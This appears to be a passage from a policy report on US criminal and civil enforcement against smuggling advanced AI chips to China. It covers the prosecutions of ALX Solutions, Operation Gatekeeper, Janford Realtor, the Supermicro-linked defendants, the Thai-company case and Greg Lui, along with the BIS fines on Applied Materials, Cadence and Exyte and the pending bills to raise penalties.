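By early December 2026, federal prosecutors had brought at least six cases over smuggled AI chips, against 16 people and one company. Three of the six came after Peters's testimony. The company and at least three of the people have pleaded guilty, and a judge in Los Angeles has sentenced one defendant to a year and a day in prison.

### What prosecutors must prove

ECRA makes it a crime to wilfully break the export rules, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Prosecutors must prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the chips needed a licence for their destination, that nobody had one, and that the defendant acted wilfully. They can prove the first two points mostly with documents, because BIS can certify how it classifies a chip and that its files contain no licence for the sale.

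Defendants are more likely to fight over wilfulness, which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that the defendant need not have known about the specific licensing rule. Appeals courts have applied the same standard to exports. A broker who has never heard of classification 3A090 can therefore be guilty if he knew that sending the chips to China was illegal. If he thought it was legal, he is not guilty, even if he was careless, but BIS could still fine him.

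Few people admit what they knew, so prosecutors look for signs of concealment. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* quotes text messages between three men accused of ordering servers for China in the names of Thai companies. Matthew Kelly had drafted a pitch to possible partners that called China "a banned country for distribution". Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly told him to remove the mention of China because it would attract the American government's attention, and added that "no one can hold it as evidence". If the messages are genuine, the men will struggle to argue that they thought the sale was legal.

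Prosecutors also have to show that the seller knew where the chips would end up. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore could receive them without a licence, so an export to Malaysia might look lawful when it left. In one Los Angeles case, the paperwork appeared valid at departure, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The November rule should make later cases easier because an unlicensed shipment to a Malaysian buyer is now usually a violation in itself. Prosecutors won't have to trace the servers to China, but they will still have to prove wilfulness.

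The year of official confusion over the headquarters test has limited bearing on these prosecutions. All six cases allege that the chips went to China or that the defendants meant them to, and the licence requirement for China itself never lapsed.

### The charges and their maximum sentences

Prosecutors usually combine an ECRA charge with others that cover the same conduct.

| Charge | What it covers | Maximum prison term per count |
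|---|---|---|
| ECRA violation or conspiracy | Wilfully exporting without a licence, or agreeing to | 20 years |
| Money laundering | Includes bringing money into the country to fund the crime | 20 years |
| Smuggling | Knowingly sending goods out of the country illegally | 10 years |
| False export filing | Giving false information in the export declaration, or failing to file one | 5 years |
| General conspiracy | Agreeing to commit a federal crime or to defraud the government | 5 years |

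An individual convicted under ECRA also faces a fine of up to $1 million. The extra charges give prosecutors another way to win a conviction, because a jury that doubts a defendant understood the licensing rules may still find that he lied on a customs form.

The maximum penalties are a poor guide to the sentence a defendant will get. Hon Ning Ho, the main defendant in the Florida case, faces five ECRA counts, three of smuggling and ten of money laundering. The maximum sentences for these counts add up to 330 years, but judges usually let most such sentences run at the same time.

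The Justice Department has not been consistent about the maximum sentence for conspiring to smuggle. It gives five years in the Supermicro case, which is the limit under the general conspiracy law, and ten years in the Texas case, which is the limit for smuggling itself.

### The cases so far

| Case | Value in the charging papers | Alleged route to China | Individuals charged | Latest reported position |
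|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | 2 | Probably one guilty plea and one prison sentence |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | 400 chips sent, more stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | 4 | Charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million | Relabelled in US warehouses, some then sent via Hong Kong | 3 | One guilty plea, two pleas of not guilty |
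| Supermicro, New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold, $510 million traced to China | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | 3 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
| Thai companies, Georgia, March 2026 | $170 million ordered, none delivered | Thailand | 3 | Charged |
| Greg Lui, Los Angeles, October 2026 | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | 1 | Charged |

These cases come to about $3 billion, excluding the Georgia order, which fell through. Epoch AI's list of known cases gives a lower total of $2.6 billion because it dates from April, before Lui's arrest. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, gets $974 million for four of the cases by counting only the Supermicro servers that prosecutors trace to China. Whichever total is used, most of it is alleged rather than proven, and the guilty pleas in Texas cover $160 million.

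### Texas and Florida

Peters pointed the House subcommittee to two sets of arrests. The Texas investigation, which prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, had already produced a conviction. Alan Hao Hsu, from a Houston suburb, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100s and H200s, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. Dennis reports that some boxes were labelled "adapter modules".

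Nicholas Ganjei, the chief federal prosecutor in southern Texas, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to the public broadcaster KEDT (2025). More than $50 million in wire transfers from China paid for the scheme. Ganjei described Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI diversion case.

The other two men charged in Texas, Fanyue "Tom" Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and were facing a jury trial in Houston as of March 2026, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors say people working for Gong, who owns a New York technology company, removed Nvidia's labels from chips in American warehouses and replaced them with labels for "Sandkyan", a company that did not exist. Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly helped to recruit inspectors for the relabelled chips and agreed to have them told not to mention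 China. When the authorities detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed what false story might get it released.

The Justice Department announced the operation on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, as The Wire China noted. Trump's announcement gives defendants no legal defence, because exporting an H200 to China required a licence then and still does, but it may help them in court. *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, observes that prosecutors present wilful export violations as serious national security crimes, not technical lapses. A defence lawyer can now ask why selling an H200 was so dangerous if the government was about to license it, though this argument would not work for Blackwell chips.

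The Florida case involves far fewer chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) accuses Ho and Cham Li of buying chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled a property deal. Brian Raymond, who had an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied some of them. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in the country on a student visa. Prosecutors say the group received $3.89 million from China and exported 400 A100s there in two shipments. The A100 is one generation older than the H100, and 400 A100s have about the computing power of 126 H100s.

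Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors want the court to order the H200s forfeited. Although the shipments were small, stopping them was important because most of the other cases began after the chips had gone.

### ALX Solutions

In August 2025, agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*, the pair founded the company near Los Angeles shortly after the first chip controls and sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Peters did not mention ALX Solutions in his written testimony.

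Investigators could identify the real buyers from the payments. ALX had received money from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one of them in January 2024, but nothing from the supposed importers. Agents also found messages on the defendants' phones about shipping chips to China through Malaysia.

In January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). In June, the defendant was sentenced to a year and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant was probably Geng or Yang, because the court, charge and value all match the ALX case.

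### Supermicro

The largest case is against three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if the company would use them itself. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the buyer allegedly produced false records so that Supermicro's staff would approve the orders. Servers worth $510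 million went to China over about three weeks in April and May 2025.

Supermicro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers on a visit in August 2025, EconoTimes reports, but prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real servers were already gone. One auditor was allegedly away from the site, staying with a buyer. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

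Switching on a random sample of the servers would have exposed the replicas, though counting boxes and reading labels would not. Asking each server for a signed reply over the network would also have worked, because a replica has no chip to provide one.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which appears inconsistent with a plea entered five weeks earlier. Under the agreement Sun must give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and two of his Taiwanese bank accounts are frozen.

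Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's sentencing is four months later. Courts often wait to sentence a cooperating witness until after the witness has testified, so that the judge can take the help into account. Sun's plea does not prove anything against Liaw, whose lawyers can tell a jury that Sun has a reason to blame someone more senior.

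### Georgia and the October arrest

The Georgia complaints, filed in March 2026, describe a scheme that the sellers' own checks stopped. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips, from a California hardware company for a Thai firm. He certified that they were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the price. Then he asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into its emails about a compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the thread. The chipmaker couldn't verify the Thai customer, and the sale collapsed. English allegedly tried again in April 2024 with a second Thai company and another 500 servers, also without success.

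Prosecutors could still charge the three men, because conspiracy requires an agreement and not a delivery. The complaints came nearly two years after the second order. If other cases take as long, many of the charges Peters announces in his promised year of enforcement will be for schemes that ended before he took office.

The most recent arrest, on 1 October, was of Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on three counts, including conspiracy to violate ECRA, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The release describes the chips as being for "Super Intelligence (SI)", the administration's name for AI of any kind.

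Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, reports that the goods were allegedly shipped through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Dennis identifies Lui's company as Earthmade Computer and reports $176 million in wire payments. An FBI official said in the release that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government". That goes further than the department's own summary, which names only China as the destination. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the government was the buyer to convict him.

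### What sentences look like in practice

The defendant sentenced in Los Angeles to a year and a day could be out after about ten months. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days a year off for good conduct, but only if their sentence is longer than a year, which is why judges add the extra day. The sentence was about a twentieth of the maximum if the conviction was for conspiracy under ECRA, or about a fifth if it was under the general conspiracy law.

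The federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges but don't bind them, help explain the gap. They put an export offence at level 26 if the defendant evaded "national security controls" and at level 14 otherwise. For someone with no criminal record who pleads guilty, the recommended sentence is usually 46 to 57 months at level 26 and 10 to 16 months at level 14. The value of the goods does not change the level, so smuggling $20 million of chips has the same starting level as smuggling $500 million.

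Defence lawyers have room to argue for the lower level in AI chip cases, because the EAR give "regional stability" as the main reason for controlling 3A090 chips. A year and a day is within the lower range, so the judge either treated the offence as the less serious kind or went far below the guidelines, as judges often do for defendants who cooperate.

An older case illustrates the prison terms possible at the higher level. A jury convicted Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, in 2019 over a scheme to send chips with military uses to China, and a judge later sentenced him to 63 months, according to the Department of Justice. That is the bottom of the range for level 26 without the reduction for a guilty plea. Shih also had to pay a $300,000 fine and about $363,000 in restitution to the tax authorities. The comparison is rough because his crimes also included mail fraud and tax offences.

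These figures can't be compared with audited profits, because prosecutors mostly publish the value of the goods. In the Georgia case, Kelly's draft pitch promised "millions of dollars in profits per order", though he was trying to recruit people and may have exaggerated. Suppose a smuggler handles $20 million worth of chips and keeps 10 per cent, which is $2 million, or $200,000 for each of the ten months in prison. The smuggler would then care at least as much about whether the court takes the money as about the length of the sentence.

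Recovering the money is difficult. In Texas the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. If the seized total was close to $50 million, it was under a third of the value of the chips in the scheme. The government can keep the property permanently only if a court orders forfeiture. Hao Global could in theory be fined twice its gain from the crime, but a shell company with no assets can't pay that fine, and much of the profit may never have been in the United States.

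Hsu's plea lowered his maximum sentence. Covering Katy News, a local outlet, reported that he faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for the export violation, and that he had agreed to cooperate in the hope of a lighter sentence. Five years is the maximum for a false export filing, while an ECRA violation carries up to 20, so prosecutors appear to have given up the ECRA charge. Sentencing was set for 18 February 2026, six days before Peters testified. Hsu is a naturalised citizen and, according to CyberScoop, also risks losing his citizenship and being deported, which may be worse than prison for some defendants.

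The government could do less well at trial than it has with guilty pleas. EconoTimes reviewed five of the prosecutions and found that a court had excluded key evidence in one. Prosecutors could still win that case if they have enough other evidence, but a case that relies on seized phones and private messages is vulnerable if the search was unlawful.

### Defendants abroad

Chang is the only defendant in the six cases whom prosecutors publicly describe as a fugitive. He lives in Taiwan, which, like China, has no extradition treaty with the United States. The United States ended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. American agents can still arrest people from these places when they travel. They arrested Zheng, who lives in Hong Kong, in March 2026, shortly before his first court appearance in California.

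Many of the people who allegedly played the most important roles have not been publicly charged. The Supermicro release mentions executives at the Southeast Asian buyer, a second broker who helped with the stickers, and customers in China, but names none of them. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have extradition treaties with the United States, but these generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and breaking an American licence rule may not be a crime there. Fraud or a false customs declaration would be a safer basis for an extradition request.

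Other governments can bring their own cases. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with B300s, an upgraded Blackwell chip, had entered China. Someone in Chang's position may be more likely to face trial in Taiwan than in Manhattan.

### Companies that report themselves

Supermicro is not a defendant, and prosecutors describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. AsiaOne reported that the company has cut ties with all three men and says the indictment had no effect on its operations. Even so, American law can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work if they meant, at least partly, to benefit it, and the alleged scheme brought Supermicro $2.5 billion in sales. Shareholders are suing the company separately, alleging that it hid the extent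 of its illegal sales to China and the weakness of its controls, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a consultancy's advice to companies.

Since March 2026, companies have had a clearer way to avoid prosecution. On 30 March the Justice Department's National Security Division, which oversees export cases, announced that it was adopting the department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy. As Alvarez & Marsal describe it, a company now benefits from a "presumption of declination", meaning that prosecutors should normally decide not to charge it, if it does all of the following:

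- reports the violation voluntarily to the National Security Division
- cooperates fully with the investigation
- fixes what went wrong

A report has to be voluntary, so a company that waits until agents arrive gets much less credit. Reporting only to BIS is also risky, because the presumption depends on reporting to the Justice Department. Even when the presumption applies, prosecutors can still bring charges if the misconduct was especially serious or widespread.

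The Bosch and Cadence cases show that self-reporting can greatly affect how a company is treated. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, which had reported itself, but Cadence had to plead guilty. According to Fortune (2026), Cadence admitted that its employees had transferred sensitive chip-design technology to a Chinese university whose supercomputers, the United States believes, support nuclear and military simulations. The facts of the two cases also differ, so self-reporting does not explain all of the difference in outcome.

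Like BIS's own discounts for self-disclosure, the policy will matter mostly to established companies. It protects the company but not its employees, and full cooperation normally means giving prosecutors the evidence against them. Deciding to report is therefore much harder when the suspect is a co-founder who sits on the board than when a compliance officer catches a salesman lying. Even if prosecutors decline to bring charges, BIS can still impose a civil fine, as it did on Bosch.

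## Setting a civil fine

BIS warns far more companies than it fines. It reports that in fiscal 2025, the year to September, it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, only some of which ended in a fine. The fines vary widely. In the twelve months before Peters testified, BIS fined Applied Materials $252.5 million, Cadence $95.3 million and Exyte $1.5 million. All three had supplied restricted Chinese organisations without a licence.

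### From a violation to a figure

The legal maximum for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is therefore the maximum for sales below $187,237. One of Exyte's violations involved two flow meters worth $993, and BIS could have fined the company 377 times their value.

BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving intent, so what the company knew mostly affects the size of the fine. BIS's guidelines for settling civil cases, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, set a starting figure based on whether the company reported itself and whether the case is "egregious". The director of the Office of Export Enforcement decides whether a case is egregious, looking mainly at how deliberate or reckless the company was, how much its managers knew, and how much the sale harmed the purpose of the controls.

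For a company that illegally sold $100 million worth of AI servers, the starting figures would be:

| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported itself | Up to half the value ($50 million) | Up to half the legal maximum ($100 million) |
| Company did not | Up to the full value ($100 million) | Up to the legal maximum ($200 million) |

Reporting itself therefore halves the most a company would start from, however bad the case.

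Until September 2024, the starting figure for an ordinary, unreported violation could not exceed $250,000. Matthew Axelrod, who then held Peters's job, told a think-tank audience that this was so "even if the transaction was a billion dollars". Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported the remark when BIS removed the limit. Peters can therefore start from a much higher figure for such violations than his predecessors could for most of the chip controls' first two years.

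BIS then raises or lowers the figure. Concealment, a pattern of violations, senior managers' involvement and a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation all count against a company. Prompt corrective action and exceptional cooperation count in its favour, and the quality of its compliance programme can count either way.

BIS also considers whether it would have granted a licence if the company had asked. That could help a seller who shipped H200s to China after January 2026, when BIS began reviewing such sales case by case. It would not help a seller of Blackwell chips, because BIS would probably have refused the licence.

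The guidelines give no weights for these factors, so nobody outside BIS can reproduce a fine exactly. A company that made an honest mistake may get only a warning letter.

Companies have good reason to settle. Before a case goes to a judge, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. One shipment can involve three, such as an unlicensed export and two false statements on the export form, and BIS can charge them all if talks fail. An administrative law judge then hears the case. (In Exyte's case, the judge would have come from the US Coast Guard, which lends BIS its judges.)

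### Why the three fines differ

| Company | Violations | Value of goods | Fine | Fine ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 56 | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Cadence | 61 | $45.3 million or more | $95.3 million | about 2.1 |
| Exyte | 13 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 |

Applied Materials' fine was 168 times Exyte's, mostly because its goods were worth 44 times as much. For each dollar of goods, BIS fined Applied Materials a little under four times as much.

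Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In September 2020 BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to sell them to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The company applied for licences but feared losing SMIC to foreign competitors while it waited, so it also began sending partly built machines to South Korea, finishing them there and shipping them to China. The day after the letter, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

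The company's trade lawyers and specialists believed that enough work in Korea would make the machines Korean. They took this test, "substantial transformation", from customs law, but it does not exist in the EAR. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* repeatedly describes their belief as a misunderstanding. BIS still fined the company twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows.

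A sincere belief that the sales were legal would have been a strong defence to a criminal charge. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials Over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). The firm also wrote that BIS had cited evidence of "active evasion", which is stronger wording than the order's. Both descriptions have some basis, because the company misread the law while redesigning its production for a single customer that BIS had just restricted.

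Such fines are rare. BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, often much less, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. BIS did not publish how it calculated this fine, but its guidelines allow a starting figure that high only when a case is egregious and the company did not report itself. Fisher-Owens, an export-controls lawyer interviewed by the sanctions-research company Kharon, thought the fine reflected a lack of "real mitigation" and BIS's view that big companies ignore small penalties. The fine was about 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue of $25.8 billion, which BIS mentioned in its order.

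**Cadence** probably did not get off more lightly, although it looks that way. Its Chinese subsidiary sold chip-design tools to the National University of Defense Technology under an alias. The address on file, 54 Beiya Road, does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus, where Cadence staff installed equipment. Nearly all the charges in BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* are for selling with "reason to know" about the violation, a more serious accusation than BIS made against Applied Materials.

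BIS valued the goods in 56 of the 61 violations at $45.3 million, and twice that is $90.6 million. The charges give no value for the other five, which would add $1.9 million at the fixed sum. The maximum fine was therefore at least $92.5 million, and somewhat more if some sales were small enough for the fixed sum to exceed twice their value. The $95.3 million fine was at or near that maximum.

BIS suspended half the fine and agreed to cancel that half once Cadence paid its criminal penalty. The criminal penalty was nearly $118 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Cadence had not reported itself, and prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperation because it did not volunteer some relevant messages or offer interviews with certain employees in China. After each department credited payments to the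 other, Cadence owed a total of a little over $140 million. That is about three times the value of the goods, compared with twice for Applied Materials.

Exyte voluntarily disclosed that its Chinese subsidiary had arranged for local distributors to deliver flow meters, pressure gauges and electrical equipment to an SMIC factory in Beijing. The subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realise that American law could cover a delivery from one Chinese company to another.

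The list of shipments in BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* makes it possible to work out the maximum:

- For ten violations, the fixed sum was higher than twice the value. Ten times $374,474 is $3.7 million.
- For the other three, twice the value was higher, and comes to $4.7 million.

BIS could therefore have fined Exyte about $8.4 million, and it imposed 18 per cent of that. When a company reports an ordinary violation itself, the starting figure is at most half the transaction value, or $1.43 million in this case. The fine was $75,000 higher, perhaps because BIS considered Exyte's compliance programme inadequate.

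### The later settlements of 2026

BIS has announced several more fines since Applied Materials'. These are the main ones of 2026:

| Month | Company | Business | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Exyte | Chip factories | $1.5 million |
| February | Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines | $252.5 million |
| February | Teledyne FLIR | Thermal cameras | $1 million |
| March | Solventum | Health care | More than $1.5 million |
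| April | Coastal PVA Technology | Brushes for cleaning silicon wafers | $1.7 million, suspended |
| June | Bosch | Sensors and software | $36 million |

BIS also fined a US Navy supplier nearly $375,000 for uploading controlled specifications to a Chinese manufacturer's website, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). The fine was about equal to the fixed sum for one violation.

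Bosch's fine fits the guidelines. The company paid $36 million, half the value of the $72 million in goods it had sold to Huawei, according to Morales (2026) in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. If BIS had used the same multiple as it did for Applied Materials, the fine would have been $144 million. Bosch was the first company to avoid prosecution under the Justice Department's new policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

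Self-reporting also helped Teledyne FLIR, which had disclosed 19 alleged violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*.

Coastal is a small Californian company that sold $400,088 worth of brushes to two SMIC businesses, mostly through distributors. Its fine was more than four times the value of the goods, twice the multiple for Applied Materials. The fine could be that high because Coastal made many small sales. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports 18 violations, so the fixed sum per violation alone allowed a fine of up to $6.7 million.

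Coastal may never pay any of the fine. BIS suspended all of it for a year because the company had shown that it could not afford much, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026). In the meantime, Coastal has to train its compliance staff, audit its exports and send BIS the results.

Neither Coastal nor Exyte's subsidiary seems to have known the rule it was breaking. Higher fines may persuade such companies to hire a compliance officer, but explaining the rules to them would be cheaper. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed that fines were rising while government training and outreach had slowed. Kamlager-Dove had made much the same complaint to Peters in February.

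### Audits and denial orders

A settlement often includes conditions as well as a fine. Applied Materials and Cadence must each audit their export compliance twice and send BIS the reports. Cadence's first report is due by March 2027 and Applied Materials' by July 2027. The audits are internal, although the guidelines also allow BIS to demand an outside auditor. An internal audit should catch the kind of legal error that Applied Materials made, if the company now asks the right questions. It is a weaker safeguard against employees who hide a customer's identity, as some of Cadence's did.

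The harshest civil penalty is an order denying export privileges. A company under a full denial order may not take part in any transaction involving goods subject to the EAR, and other companies may not export such goods to it or service those it already has. For Applied Materials, which made about 90 per cent of its revenue overseas, such an order could do far more damage than a $252.5 million fine. BIS imposed a three-year denial order on the company but suspended it, and will drop the order if the company pays the fine and completes its audits on time.

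BIS can also issue denial orders against people convicted of certain crimes, and issued 29 in fiscal 2025. Many of the people named had smuggled guns or ammunition to Mexico, and the orders often ran for ten years from conviction. BIS could also issue these orders against convicted chip smugglers, which would make it harder for them to return to the trade openly. However, someone who had set up a front company before could set up another in a different person's name.

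### The five-year limit

BIS normally has five years from a violation to bring a civil case. It can ask a company to sign a "tolling agreement", which pauses that time limit while the investigation continues. Under the guidelines, signing counts in the company's favour, but refusing does not count against it. According to the Justice Department, Cadence agreed to pause the time limit. This helps explain how BIS could charge the company in 2025 over sales that began in 2015.

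BIS seems to use most of the five years it has to act on a violation. It settled with Exyte, Applied Materials and Coastal less than three months before the fifth anniversary of the first completed sale in each case. These cases may take that long, or the approaching deadline may push both sides to settle.

The first AI chip controls date from October 2022, so October 2027 is the earliest the time limit could bar a fine for violating them. If BIS takes as long over AI chip cases as it did over those three cases, its first fines in them would come in the second half of 2027, after the year for which Peters promised more enforcement.

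### No fine yet for smuggled AI chips

Cadence's design tools, Applied Materials' machines and Exyte's factory equipment could all help China make its own chips, but none of the three companies smuggled AI chips. The later settlements of 2026 didn't involve AI chips either. As of early December 2026, BIS appears to have fined nobody for smuggling them.

The most prominent cases that could lead to a civil fine remain unresolved. In a joint statement on 17 November, Commerce and the Justice Department said the Megaspeed investigation was still ongoing (Department of Justice, 2026). Huizenga complained in February that TSMC had not been penalized, and the company is not among those that settled in the cases above.

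There are good reasons for the lack of fines. Deliberate smuggling belongs in criminal court, and BIS may wait for the outcome of a criminal case because the guidelines let it be more lenient with a company that already faces heavy criminal penalties. Many alleged smugglers also worked through front companies, from which BIS could collect almost nothing.

These reasons apply much less to the solvent companies that supplied the smugglers. A distributor that ignored obvious warning signs may have had no criminal intent, but BIS could still fine it, and the guidelines treat missed red flags as a reason for a stronger response. The sums could be very large. If BIS established that a company had illegally exported $510 million worth of servers, the amount prosecutors say reached China in the Supermicro case, the maximum fine would be $1.02 billion. That is four times what Applied Materials paid.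 (BIS has not announced any such charge against Supermicro, whose compliance staff the defendants allegedly deceived.)

Even in an ordinary case that the company itself reported, the starting figure for the fine could be as high as $255 million. BIS could therefore impose a record fine over AI chips without a new law, provided it has evidence against a company that can pay.

### What the official totals count

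Peters and BIS have published different totals for 2025, but both are consistent with BIS's underlying figures:

| Period | Civil fines | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| Fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) | $108 million | $171 million | $279 million |
| Calendar 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | $324 million |

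Peters's rounded figures for fiscal 2025 add up to $278 million. The fiscal and calendar 2025 totals overlap by nine months, so adding them would count those months twice. Almost all of the $45 million difference between them comes from criminal cases in the last three months of 2025. BIS calls the rise from calendar 2024 to 2025 "18-fold", but its rounded figures show a rise of about 20-fold.

Most of the increase came from Cadence, whose $95.3 million fine made up 88 per cent of all civil fines in fiscal 2025. The other fines totalled less than $13 million, not much more than the total for calendar 2024.

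The totals also overstate what companies paid. BIS counted Cadence's civil fine in full, including the half it had agreed to cancel. If it also counted the criminal penalty in full, Cadence accounts for about $213 million of the $279 million, although the company owed only a little over $140 million. The true total would then be closer to $210 million.

The comparison with 2024 also makes 2025 look better, because penalties in 2024 were low. Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) notes that in 2023 BIS fined Seagate, a maker of disk drives, $300 million for supplying Huawei. That fine alone nearly equals the total BIS counted for calendar 2025, including criminal cases. Annual penalty totals depend mostly on whether BIS happened to finish a very large case that year.

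Indictments are a steadier measure. BIS counted 112 in calendar year 2024 and 162 in 2025, an increase of 45 per cent. The totals cover every kind of controlled good, including guns, so they are of little use for measuring enforcement on AI chips.

The known civil fines of 2026 come to about $295 million, nearly three times the figure for all of 2025. Applied Materials' fine makes up 86 per cent of that, and BIS announced it 13 days before Peters testified. The fines BIS has announced since the hearing total about $40 million, of which Bosch owes $36 million.

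## Raising the maximum fine, and whether it would deter

By early December 2026, Congress had not approved the higher fines Peters asked for. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would let BIS fine a company up to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation, up from about $374,000 or twice the value. The bill has sponsors from both parties. On its own, it would probably do little against smugglers, because a higher maximum deters only sellers who expect BIS to catch them and have money to lose.

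### The penalty bills

Keith Self and Michael McCaul, both Texas Republicans, introduced the House version on 28 October 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025) would replace two figures in ECRA and apply the new ones only to violations committed on or after the day it becomes law. The U.S. Senate's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* has the same figures and start date. It comes from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. According to wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, a bill-tracking page, Kennedy introduced it as S. 4883 on 24 June 2026 and it went to the Banking Committee.

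Because of its start date, the bill could not increase any fine over the servers in the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026 and BIS then took nearly five years over a case, as it did with Exyte and Applied Materials, the first fine under the new maximum would come in late 2031. Companies might become more careful before then, since anyone planning a sale in 2027 would know about the higher maximum.

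The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Self's bill on 22 April 2026, along with several others on enforcement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) gives these votes:

| Bill | Purpose | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5853 | Higher civil fines | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8202 | Ten years to bring a case | 44–0 |
| H.R. 6322 | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | 43–1 |
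| H.R. 4505 | More export control officers abroad | 41–3 |
| H.R. 8288 | Help for companies trying to comply | 39–5 |

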